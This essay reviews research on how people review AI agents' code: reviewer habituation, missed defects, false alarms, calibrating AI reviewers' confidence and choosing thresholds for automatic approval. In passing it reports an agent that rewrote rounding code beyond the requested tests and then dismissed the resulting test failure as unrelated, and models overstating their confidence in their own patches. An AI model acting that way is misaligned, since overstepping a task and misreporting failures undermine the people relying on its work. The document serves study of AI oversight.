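Reviewing a pull request takes more thought than answering a prompt, but it may become routine too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 reviews that 400 people submitted over seven months in 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects. The researchers put each person's reviews in order, then divided the pooled reviews into ten stages of experience.

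| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Even in the last stage, most reviews did not approve the change, so the reviewers were far from rubber-stamping. The approval rate also rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when the researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. About half the reviewers became more likely to approve, and 28% became less likely.

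*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same 400 people, describes the shift as real but small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It also found that reviewers' comments got neither shorter nor less specific, so the 22% fall was in how often they commented.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have become habituated, learned from good results to trust the agents, or been overloaded. The median wait between a pull request being opened and reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This fits a growing backlog, but the researchers note that it could also reflect a change in when agents submitted their work. They lean towards habituation under a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

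A drop in comments doesn't by itself show that reviewers are checking less carefully. Reviewers comment largely to point out problems, so if the code improved, they would approve more and comment less even if they checked just as carefully.

In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of changes written by agents and 37.8% of those written by people. By June, in the same projects, they approved agents' changes about ten percentage points more often than people's, so they had not simply become more lenient with everyone. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against the idea that approvals rose only because the agents improved.

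But the changes a reviewer sees can improve as the reviewer gains experience. Someone who works with an agent for months may learn which tasks to give it and how to word the instructions, and would then be right to approve more of its work. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't distinguish this from complacency. If the share of defective changes fell from 5% to 2%, a defect would have to cause a loss of about 24 hours of work, up from about 9.5, to justify a 20-minute read, and people should then read less. If the share stayed at 5%, reading less would let more defects through.

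Other field data are mixed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. They present this as the opposite of habituation, but habituation could still be occurring if each review is becoming lighter as more changes get one. They also caution that such trends can reverse with the method of analysis. Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer or as the author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code,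 which could reflect closer scrutiny or worse code.

### Looking longer and finding more

Approval rates and comment counts are only indirect evidence of how closely people look. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to measure this. They asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Each passage was labelled for only some participants, so any difference in how they read it came from the label, not the code.

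Participants looked at AI-labelled code for longer. The effect was negligible for very short passages, but they spent about 15 extra seconds, or 60% longer, on the most complex one, which was 25 lines long. The length of their eye jumps didn't change. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of closer reading, and conclude that people gave AI-labelled code more time but the same scrutiny. That measure is debatable, since someone who stares at a difficult line for longer may be thinking harder about it. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score how many of them participants found, so it isn't known whether the extra time helped.

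The eye-tracking results suggest that people start out, if anything, wary of AI-written code rather than careless with it. The order in which participants saw the files had no clear effect on how long they looked, but four files in an hour are too few to wear anyone down. The GitHub reviewers, by comparison, did a median of 17 reviews each over weeks or months, often of the same agent's work.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured whether people found defects in a coding agent's work. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom described checking less once the AI had proved reliable. They then gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with the agent. Depending on the task, the agent's first attempt was correct, had a visible failure that the automatic checks caught, or had a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers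 told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

People caught 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A passing check is itself a kind of automated approval, so this is not a pure test of how people work without a verdict. But in 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond accepting the passing check, such as running an example or asking the agent to check its work.

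Most of the failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a gym member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the mistake, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Only 35 of the 71 cases included evidence that revealed the defect, and in five of those the participant saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant. Requiring people to check something before approving would achieve little, since nearly all of them already did.

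A visible failure may sharpen people's attention, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. If a single success restores trust, the long runs of good output that agents now produce would prepare people badly for the next defect. However, only six people contributed to the second figure, and overall detection was about the same before and after a visible failure.

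People sometimes improved over repeated tasks. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Detection of silent defects then rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks tended to be better aimed, and they were better at recognising a defect when the evidence was in front of them. Some of the gain may have come from practice or from suspecting a trap, as one participant did. Developers who approve agents' work all day rarely find out how that work performed.

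## How false alarms make people ignore flags

A flag should interrupt the routine of approving, but it only works if people take it seriously. When agents rarely make mistakes, most flags are false alarms, and people quickly learn this.

### Better agents, less believable flags

In the example of 1,000 changes, the AI reviewer flags 80% of the defective changes and 10% of the sound ones. It therefore flags defective changes at eight times the rate of sound ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a change is defective by eight.

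At a base rate of 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19 and a flag raises them to 8 to 19, so flag precision is 30%. At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99 and a flag raises them to only 8 to 99, so precision is 7.5%. The table shows how the same AI reviewer would perform with better and worse agents.

| Defective changes per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
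| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% |

When defects fall by 80%, from 50 to 10, flags fall by only 21%, from 135 to 107. The person checking the flags has nearly as much to read but finds a fifth as many defects. To keep precision at 30%, the AI reviewer would have to cut its false-positive rate from 10% to 1.9% without missing more defects. AI reviewers do improve, but they have to improve about as fast as the agents to keep their flags equally believable.

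Even at 7.5% precision, many flags deserve a look. By the break-even rule, a 20-minute read of a flagged change is worthwhile if an escaped defect would cause more than about 6.4 hours of work, compared with over 200 hours for an approved change. It is sensible for a developer to look at these flags and dismiss most of them, but a developer who stops looking loses most of the AI reviewer's benefit.

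### The cry-wolf effect

Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for a weakened response to an alarm that has often been false. People may respond less often, respond late because they check for themselves first, dismiss every alarm, or switch the system off. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...*, a study of cockpit alerts, pilots complied less as the share of false alerts rose.

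Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, studied the effect with 32 students who did two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. The other groups each had a voice alert that was either perfect, prone to false alarms, or prone to misses. Each imperfect alert was right in 60% of trials.

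| | No alert | Perfect | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that set off the alert | n/a | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alarms | n/a | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Seconds to respond to a true alarm | 0.91 (same failures, no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Students with the false-alarm system took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect system. They still reported a failure after 93% of true alarms, so they were not ignoring the alarms. They were probably checking the gauge before they acted, but they checked it poorly, since they also accepted 35% of the false alarms. They were slower and less accurate than students with no alert.

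False alarms also made students rely less on the system when it was silent. The system that gave false alarms never missed a failure, and the researchers had told students which kind of error to expect, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alert sounded. But they tracked the target worse than the group with the perfect alert, even before any alarm in the trial, which suggests they were watching the gauge anyway. Misses did not affect both responses to alarms and reliance on silence, because students with the miss-prone system responded to its alarms as quickly as students with the perfect one. The result agrees with the digit experiment by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in which inaccurate red cues made students rely less on the green ones.

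A developer annoyed by false flags may rely less on the AI reviewer, read approved changes more carefully, and catch some of the defects it missed. But the extra reading would take time from other work, just as the students' extra watching hurt their tracking.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses partly because people notice them more. This probably applies to code review too. A developer can often see within minutes that a flag is wrong, but may never hear about a defect the AI reviewer missed. People may therefore judge an AI reviewer mostly by its false alarms, even when its misses are more dangerous.

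The experiment had only about eight students in each group. It also couldn't test a precision anywhere near 7.5%. Failures occurred in half of all trials, so even a system that sounded every time would have a precision of 50%. The false-alarm system's precision was 56%.

### The 70% threshold

In 2007, psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon drew on earlier experiments to propose a rule of thumb that people do worse with an aid than without it if the aid is right less than about 70% of the time. The cockpit study puts the threshold at about 75%.

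Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) tested the idea for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management*, using a more formal analysis of 12 studies. More reliable aids did help more, and the estimated break-even point, where an aid neither helps nor harms, was 65% reliability. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so an aid that is right half the time could be either useful or harmful.

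A larger problem is that overall accuracy can be high even when most flags are false. At a base rate of 1%, the AI reviewer in the example gives the correct verdict on 899 of 1,000 changes. It easily passes the 70% test, although more than nine in ten of its flags are false. A reviewer that approved everything would be right 99% of the time but would catch no problems.

Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that aircraft may come too close to each other. It scored above the threshold when all the cases where it correctly gave no warning counted in its favour, but below 39%, the bottom of the confidence interval, when none of them did.

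Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between flag precision and how much an aid helped, although precision seems a better measure because it describes what people experience when an alarm sounds. There are too few studies to rule out a link, but without clearer evidence of one, there is no well-supported minimum precision for AI reviewers to meet.

### Alarms at work

Experienced workers may cope with false alarms better than students do. Air traffic controllers, for example, have a lot of practice with them. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at the American facilities that handle aircraft between airports.

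Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, found no sign of a cry-wolf effect in radar records from 497 conflict alerts, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts didn't ignore more true alerts or respond to them more slowly, and aircraft there didn't come too close together more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

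That last finding may explain the others, because the controllers were already following the aircraft and didn't need the alert to tell them where to look. By contrast, a developer who opens an agent's pull request for the first time has to work out what the code does before judging the flag. Developers who know the code well may resist the cry-wolf effect better, but agents are producing more and more code that nobody knows well.

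Hospitals have the same problem with software that warns doctors about, for example, dangerous combinations of drugs. Researchers call it alert fatigue and often use the override rate, the share of alerts that doctors dismiss, as a sign of it. But a high override rate may not indicate fatigue, because dismissing an irrelevant alert is the right response. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of the 22 systematic reviews they examined gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a lasting fall, from an earlier baseline, in how often people respond appropriately to alerts.

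In another study, doctors wrongly dismissed drug-interaction alerts more often than other types, although those alerts didn't have the highest override rate overall. The doctors may have underestimated how serious drug interactions were. If they had been dismissing everything out of fatigue, the override rates should have been similar across types. Showing the severity more clearly might therefore work better than narrowing the alerts, because narrowing them could cause dangerous misses.

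### How often developers act on AI comments

Data from AI code review are ambiguous in the same way, because a comment that leads to no change may have been wrong, trivial, or correct but ignored. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers in the 278,790 conversations mentioned earlier, which were about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by people.

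Developers adopted nearly as many suggestions from human reviewers (about 14,500) as from AI reviewers (about 14,600). But the AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and the human reviewers made 25,673, so developers did not adopt about 73,400 of the AI suggestions, compared with about 11,200 of the human ones. Even when an AI reviewer contributes as much as human reviewers, developers can still learn that its typical comment isn't worth acting on.

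Atlassian, a software company, reports a much smaller gap for its own AI reviewer, Rovo Dev. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed evaluation written mostly by Atlassian employees, covers a year in which the tool posted over 54,000 comments on the company's code. In the latest week measured, in July 2025, 38.7% of Rovo Dev's comments led to a code change, compared with 44.5% of people's comments. Atlassian's developers may differ from open-source volunteers, and Rovo Dev filters its comments before posting them.

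*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) estimates that developers at Google resolved about 40% of the comments from a tool called AutoCommenter. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers marked 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved and 21.3% as "Won't Fix". Much of the variation arises because studies define acting on a comment differently.

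| Study | What counts | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code is closer to the suggestion than to the original | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues | A related change follows (human-written code) and gets merged | 24.5% | 47.6% |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | The next commit changes the lines and resolves the issue | 38.7% | 44.5% |
| *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices* | Later edits resolve the comment (estimate) | about 40% | n/a |
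| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | A developer marks the comment "Resolved" | 73.8% | n/a |

The highest figure is the least informative because the company required developers to settle the status of each comment, and the analysis left out comments that were still open. Marking a comment "Resolved" also takes only one click. The share of comments marked this way ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another.

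User ratings aren't much better as a measure of precision. At Google, developers clicked a feedback button on only about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in the review system. Anthropic's figure for findings marked as incorrect has the same weakness if its engineers give feedback as rarely.

It is hard to tell whether developers suffer from alert fatigue. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.7% of AI suggestions about defects and 16.8% of those about general code improvement. Such similar rates could mean that developers dismiss AI suggestions without much regard to their content, by the reasoning Ray and colleagues apply to hospitals. But the rates for people's suggestions were also fairly close, at 53.7% and 59.2%, and fatigue with AI would not explain that. A better test would follow the same developers over time and measure how often they act on flags known to be correct.

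### False flags and trivial ones

People learn to ignore an AI reviewer that raises false flags, which report problems that don't exist, or trivial flags, which report real problems that aren't worth their time. To reduce false flags, the reviewer has to analyze the code more accurately, while reducing trivial ones takes a stricter standard for what to report.

Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. The replies fell into these groups:

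| Reason for not adopting the suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| It was wrong or would have broken the code | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| It was unnecessary, or the code already handled the problem | 16.4% |
| The developer said the problem was fixed, but no matching change appeared | 11.2% |
| The developer preferred a different style or approach | 10.2% |
| The developer put it off (calculated from the remainder) | 8.5% |
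| Unclear | 1.0% |

In about 44% of these cases, the developer seems to have accepted that there was a problem, since they fixed it another way, said it was fixed, or put it off. The adoption rate therefore understates how often the AI reviewer was right. But at least 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started got no reply. Developers may have replied mainly to suggestions they found worth arguing with, and the unanswered ones may have been worse.

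Some false flags come from missing context. One Atlassian engineer complained that Rovo Dev had treated JavaScript code as PHP, a different programming language. Other false flags raise a reasonable concern about code that is safe for reasons the AI reviewer can't see.

In a small experiment by the AI company Imbue, an AI reviewer often found something to say about good code. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes 15 bug fixes that had passed every test. The reviewer raised issues with eight of them. In six cases it only asked for more tests, which is reasonable advice but not evidence of a defect. In the other two it pointed to possible logic or runtime errors, which may have been real, since passing tests doesn't prove that code is correct.

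Imbue then gave the comments to another AI agent to fix, and one of the working fixes broke. In one case the company describes, the reviewer had asked only for extra tests on colour-conversion code. The agent added them but also rewrote the rounding. A test then failed, and the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes. A person who had seen too many trivial flags might have ignored the comment, and in this case that would have been better.

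When agents handle the flags, too much compliance can be a larger risk than ignoring them. Longer comments made overcompliance worse. A weaker model changed an average of 46 lines after reading the full explanations and 19 after reading summaries. Telling the agent it could skip issues it wasn't confident about eliminated the worst failures.

### What fewer flags cost in misses

The obvious remedy for too many false flags is to raise the flag threshold so that the AI reviewer reports only the most suspicious changes, but this also makes it miss more defects. Suppose it gives each change a suspicion score, and the scores for sound and defective changes form two bell curves of equal width. With ten defects in 1,000 changes, raising the threshold until precision is back at 30% cuts the false flags from 99 to about ten. It also cuts the true flags from eight to about four, so the AI reviewer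 misses about six defects instead of two.

If nobody reads approved changes, the higher threshold would catch more defects only if people handled true flags about twice as well when flags were more precise. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study showed nothing close to that difference, since they still recognised 93% of failures after a true alarm. But their alarms were right 56% of the time, and people might ignore flags that are right only 7.5% of the time. The higher threshold also cuts the number of flagged changes from 107 to about 14, which may be reason enough to choose it when defects are easy to fix.

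Filtering the AI reviewer's flags has a similar drawback. A filter that only removes flags cannot catch a defect the reviewer missed. But a good filter, such as a two-stage classifier that rechecks what its first stage flagged, may remove many false flags for each true flag it removes. Atlassian says that Rovo Dev's early filters improved precision "albeit giving up recall", where recall is the share of real problems that a reviewer reports.

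Atlassian later trained a model to predict which comments would lead to a code change, and posted only those that scored above a threshold. This helped raise the share of comments that led to changes to 40–45%, with about as many comments as before. When the company extended the tool to all of its own code repositories, the share fell from about 40% to 33%, and recovered only after the company retrained the model on more varied comments.

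A filter trained this way also learns from developers' mistakes. If they regularly ignore correct warnings about a rare security problem, the filter will learn to hide those warnings, and developers won't see the flags that might have changed their habit. A high rate of code changes also doesn't mean that the AI reviewer finds most problems. When Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared Rovo Dev's comments with earlier human reviews, only 7% of pull requests had an AI comment that matched a person's in both place and meaning. Some of Rovo Dev's other comments were surely useful, but it evidently didn't mention much of what people had noticed.

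Ranking flags by severity, as Anthropic's AI reviewer does, keeps every flag on the list. But a developer who reads only the top of the list in effect approves the rest, including any serious defect that the AI reviewer has rated as minor. Severity alone is also a poor guide to what to read first, since it would rank an unlikely catastrophe above a probable and fairly serious bug. It would be better to rank flags by the chance that the flag is right multiplied by the loss if the defect escaped. Extra severity levels may not improve people's responses either, as the cockpit study found no benefit from three levels of alert over two.

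Grouping duplicates can have the smallest downside. Suppose the 99 false flags come from 20 recurring complaints, such as a missing check for empty input, while the eight true flags are all different. Grouping would leave 28 items to read, 29% of them real, without changing the threshold. But flags with the same wording may differ in substance. If a missing check is harmless in 19 places but can corrupt a payment in the twentieth, a developer who looks at one random example and dismisses the group will miss the defect 95% of the time.

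## Turning an AI verdict into a reliable confidence score

To rank flags by expected loss, people need an estimate of how likely each change is to be defective. Any AI reviewer can produce such a number, but it is useful for deciding what to read only if it matches how often defects occur and is usually higher for defective changes than for sound ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the AI reviewer in the example assigns each of the 1,000 changes one of four probabilities of being defective. It approves changes it scores at 0.1% or 1% and flags the rest.

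| Stated chance of a defect | Changes | Defective | Observed share | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 265 | 7 | 2.6% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 30 |
| 90% | 35 | 20 | 57% | 33 |

If the scores were calibrated, the stated chance would match the observed share in every row. This reviewer is overconfident, because both its approvals and its flags are wrong more often than their scores imply.

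Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a reliability table into one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the share of cases in each row:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.265 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.035 × 33 ≈ 4.8 percentage points

The flags account for more than four of the 4.8 points, but the small gaps among the approvals may do more harm. By the break-even rule, if the score gives a 1% chance of a defect, a 20-minute read is worthwhile only if an escaped defect would cause more than about 48 hours of work. At the observed defect rate of 2.6%, that threshold drops to about 18 hours. Someone who trusted the score would therefore skip many reads that were worth doing.

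In addition to calibration, a reviewer needs discrimination, the ability to separate defective changes from sound ones. A reviewer that scored every change at 5% would have an ECE of zero, since 5% of the changes are defective, but its scores would not help anyone choose which ones to read. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective change gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the reviewer that scores everything at 5%, about 0.90 for the reviewer in the table, and 1 for a perfect one.

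### Where the scores come from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. One way to get a confidence score is to read those probabilities. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a common version, which asks the model whether a proposed answer is true or false and takes the probability of the token for "true". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead has the model write a confidence such as 0.7 or 0.9, and averages over the digits it might have written:

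confidence = Σ *P*(*d*) × (*d*/10 + 0.05), for each digit *d* from 0 to 9

If the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 60% and the digit 7 a probability of 40%, the score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87.

Token probabilities cost almost nothing extra, but many vendors don't provide them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

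Asking the model to state its confidence as a number works with any model and takes a single call. Researchers used to advise against it because models tended to be overconfident and to favour a few round numbers. Hsiao found that this advice is out of date for some newer models. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 judged summaries, their stated confidence was more reliable on subjective criteria than a score based on token probabilities, while the reverse was true of earlier GPT models. GPT-5.4 still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.7% on a test of whether texts were faithful to their sources. Its ECE fell to 9.1% when the prompt warned the model that it had been overconfident and asked it to argue both sides before answering. The same additions cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECE from 9.1% to 3.3%, and most of the improvement came from the warning.

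Hsiao left out coding tasks, where the results are mixed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models each reviewed their own patches for 100 difficult programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.58, and the other two models scored slightly lower. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs before giving a number reduced overconfidence for all three, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. It also seemed to improve discrimination for two of them, though the differences were not statistically significant.

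*EET* (2026) reports better results on the easier benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the agent and model, 63.6% to 92.6% of patches scored above 90 passed their tests, compared with 8.7% to 13.8% of those scored below 40. The scores clearly help separate patches that pass from those that fail, but the paper is generous in calling them reasonably well calibrated, since a score above 90 can mean a 63.6% pass rate. The tasks may have varied more in difficulty, which would make successes easier to tell from failures.

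A third method is to run the same reviewer several times and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence score. The cost rises with each run, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question. On 77% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples, but that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. In a test of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions, agreement, stated confidence and the probability of "true" did about equally well, though the sample was too small to rank them. These are older models answering exam questions, so the figures may not apply to current code reviewers.

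Repeated runs can also catch more defects. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested an AI auditor on short functions with defects that the visible tests had missed. One reading by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the defects. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of correct functions. Flagging a function if any of eight readings flags it is partly a compute-heavy way of lowering the flag threshold.

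Agreement across different models seems more convincing, but their errors overlap too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* models make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they provide roughly as much information as

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

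independent models. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of similar accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

Unanimity was still informative, because Kohli's figures imply that the majority was right only about 63% of the time when judges disagreed. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to send a case to a person, although agreement is only a weak reason not to. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another from the same family.

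### Recalibrating with labelled cases

An organisation can correct overconfident scores if it has enough changes whose true state it knows. The simplest method is binning:

1. Collect changes that people have checked in full, or that have been through thorough tests, and record which were defective.
2. Run the AI reviewer on them with the same model, prompt and supporting information it will have in use.
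3. Group the changes by score and work out the share of each group that was defective.
4. Replace each future score with the observed share for its group.
5. Check the new scores on labelled changes that played no part in the earlier steps.

In the example, a score of 1% becomes 2.6% and a score of 50% becomes 20%. This brings the ECE on those 1,000 changes to zero by construction, so the final check needs different changes. The AUROC stays at 0.90 because the scores keep the same order.

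Estimates are imprecise for groups with few defects. The 0.5% figure for the safest group rests on three defects, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, needs fewer labels because it estimates only two numbers. But one curve may not suit every kind of change. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) calls a single curve unreliable for tasks such as program repair, and reports better results from scoring smaller parts of each edit and fitting curves locally.

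Recalibration can't make scores better at separating correct patches from incorrect ones. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Platt scaling cut GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The scores were then accurate for the patches as a group, but with an AUROC of 0.58 they were little help in choosing which patches to read.

Recalibrated scores can also go wrong if the prompt changes. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four AI reviewers for the probability that a patch would fail. Some prompts treated both kinds of mistake as equally serious, and others treated approving a bad patch as ten times as serious as rejecting a good one. The probability should have stayed the same because the patch did, but it moved by between 13.6 and 16.9 points on average. Much of that was ordinary variation between runs. The remaining movement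 was between 2.0 and 6.8 points and was statistically clear for three of the four reviewers.

Even so, the change affected decisions. When the researchers applied the ten-to-one rule in code, the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt led to smaller losses for all four reviewers. One reviewer, Mistral, often gave the exact probability the prompt named as the cut-off for rejection. It is therefore safer to ask an AI reviewer only how likely a defect is, and to apply the costs afterwards in code. But good scores don't guarantee that any approvals are worthwhile. In a test where half the patches failed, the ten-to-one rule accepted almost no patches when applied to the equal-cost probabilities.

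### Choosing a threshold

With usable scores, an organisation can let the AI reviewer's approval stand for the changes that look safest and send the rest to people. Coverage is the share of cases the AI decides alone, and risk is the error rate among them. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. These are four points on the curve for the example:

| Highest score approved without a person | Coverage | Defective share of those approved |
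|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 96.5% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 100% | 5.0% |

The curve would be flat for the reviewer that scores every change at 5%, because reading the changes it ranks riskiest would be no better than reading a random selection.

The highest coverage at which the risk looks acceptable may be too high. The labelled changes may contain unusually few defects by luck, and someone who compares many thresholds is likely to pick one that benefited from that luck. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a method that accounts for this. They applied it to AI judges that choose the better of two texts, and wanted the judges to agree with most people in at least a chosen share of the cases they decided.

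The same method can limit defects among approved changes. Suppose an organisation will accept a defect rate of at most 2% among changes approved without human review, and a 10% chance that the method picks a threshold that breaks this limit. The method starts with the strictest threshold. Of the 600 labelled changes scored at 0.1%, three are defective. The highest true defect rate that would still produce three or fewer defects at least 10% of the time is about 1.1%. This is below 2%, so the threshold passes.

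The next threshold lets through 865 changes with ten defects. Its upper bound is about 1.8%, so it passes too. The one after that lets through 965 changes with 30 defects. Its observed rate is above 2%, so it fails and the procedure stops. The organisation uses the last threshold that passed, which covers 86.5% of changes. If the limit were 1.5%, the second threshold would have failed despite an observed rate of 1.2%, and coverage would drop to 60%.

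The guarantee depends on testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. Testing every threshold separately and then picking the best result would give unsafe thresholds more chances to pass by luck.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled changes are independent draws from the same mix as future ones. It also assumes the labels are correct, so it doesn't cover defects that the labellers missed. It applies only to the average, so the approved changes could have a defect rate of 1% overall but 10% among changes to payment logic, unless the organisation runs the procedure separately for payment changes, with enough labels for them.

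For code review, the error limit should apply only to approvals. Jung and colleagues count any judgment that matches the human majority as a success, which makes sense when comparing two texts, either of which could be better. But if 950 of 1,000 changes are good, an AI reviewer that approved them all would be right 95% of the time, so a guarantee that 95% of its verdicts are correct would be useless.

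In one experiment, Jung and colleagues used 500 labelled comparisons of summaries and aimed for 90% agreement with people. The AI judges decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, about the rate the method guarantees. Treating GPT-4's scores as already calibrated let it decide 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42.0% of splits. Choosing the threshold from GPT-4's observed error rate, with no margin for sampling error, met the target in 47.5%.

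To produce each score, the researchers prompted the model several times with examples of different people's preferences and averaged the results, imitating a group of human annotators. For GPT-4 judging chatbot answers, this cut the ECE from 0.217 with token probabilities to 0.095, and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. The method needs several calls per case, although cheaper models can handle many cases first and pass on only those with low confidence scores.

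*SCOPE* (2026) offers a newer guarantee that limits the expected share of errors among the judgments an AI judge accepts. Jung and colleagues' guarantee is stricter in one respect, because it limits the chance that an organisation's particular labelled set produces a bad threshold.

### Too few labels and changing conditions

An organisation may be unable to establish a safe threshold because defects are rare. With 200 labelled changes in the same proportions as the example, the AI reviewer would approve 173, including two defective ones. The observed rate would still be 1.2%, but the upper bound would rise to about 3.1%, above the 2% limit, so the threshold would fail. To show with the same confidence that at most 0.1% of approvals are defective, an organisation would need about 2,300 labelled approvals with no defects. It therefore needs the most labels to automate its most sensitive changes,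 which are likely to be the ones for which it has the fewest.

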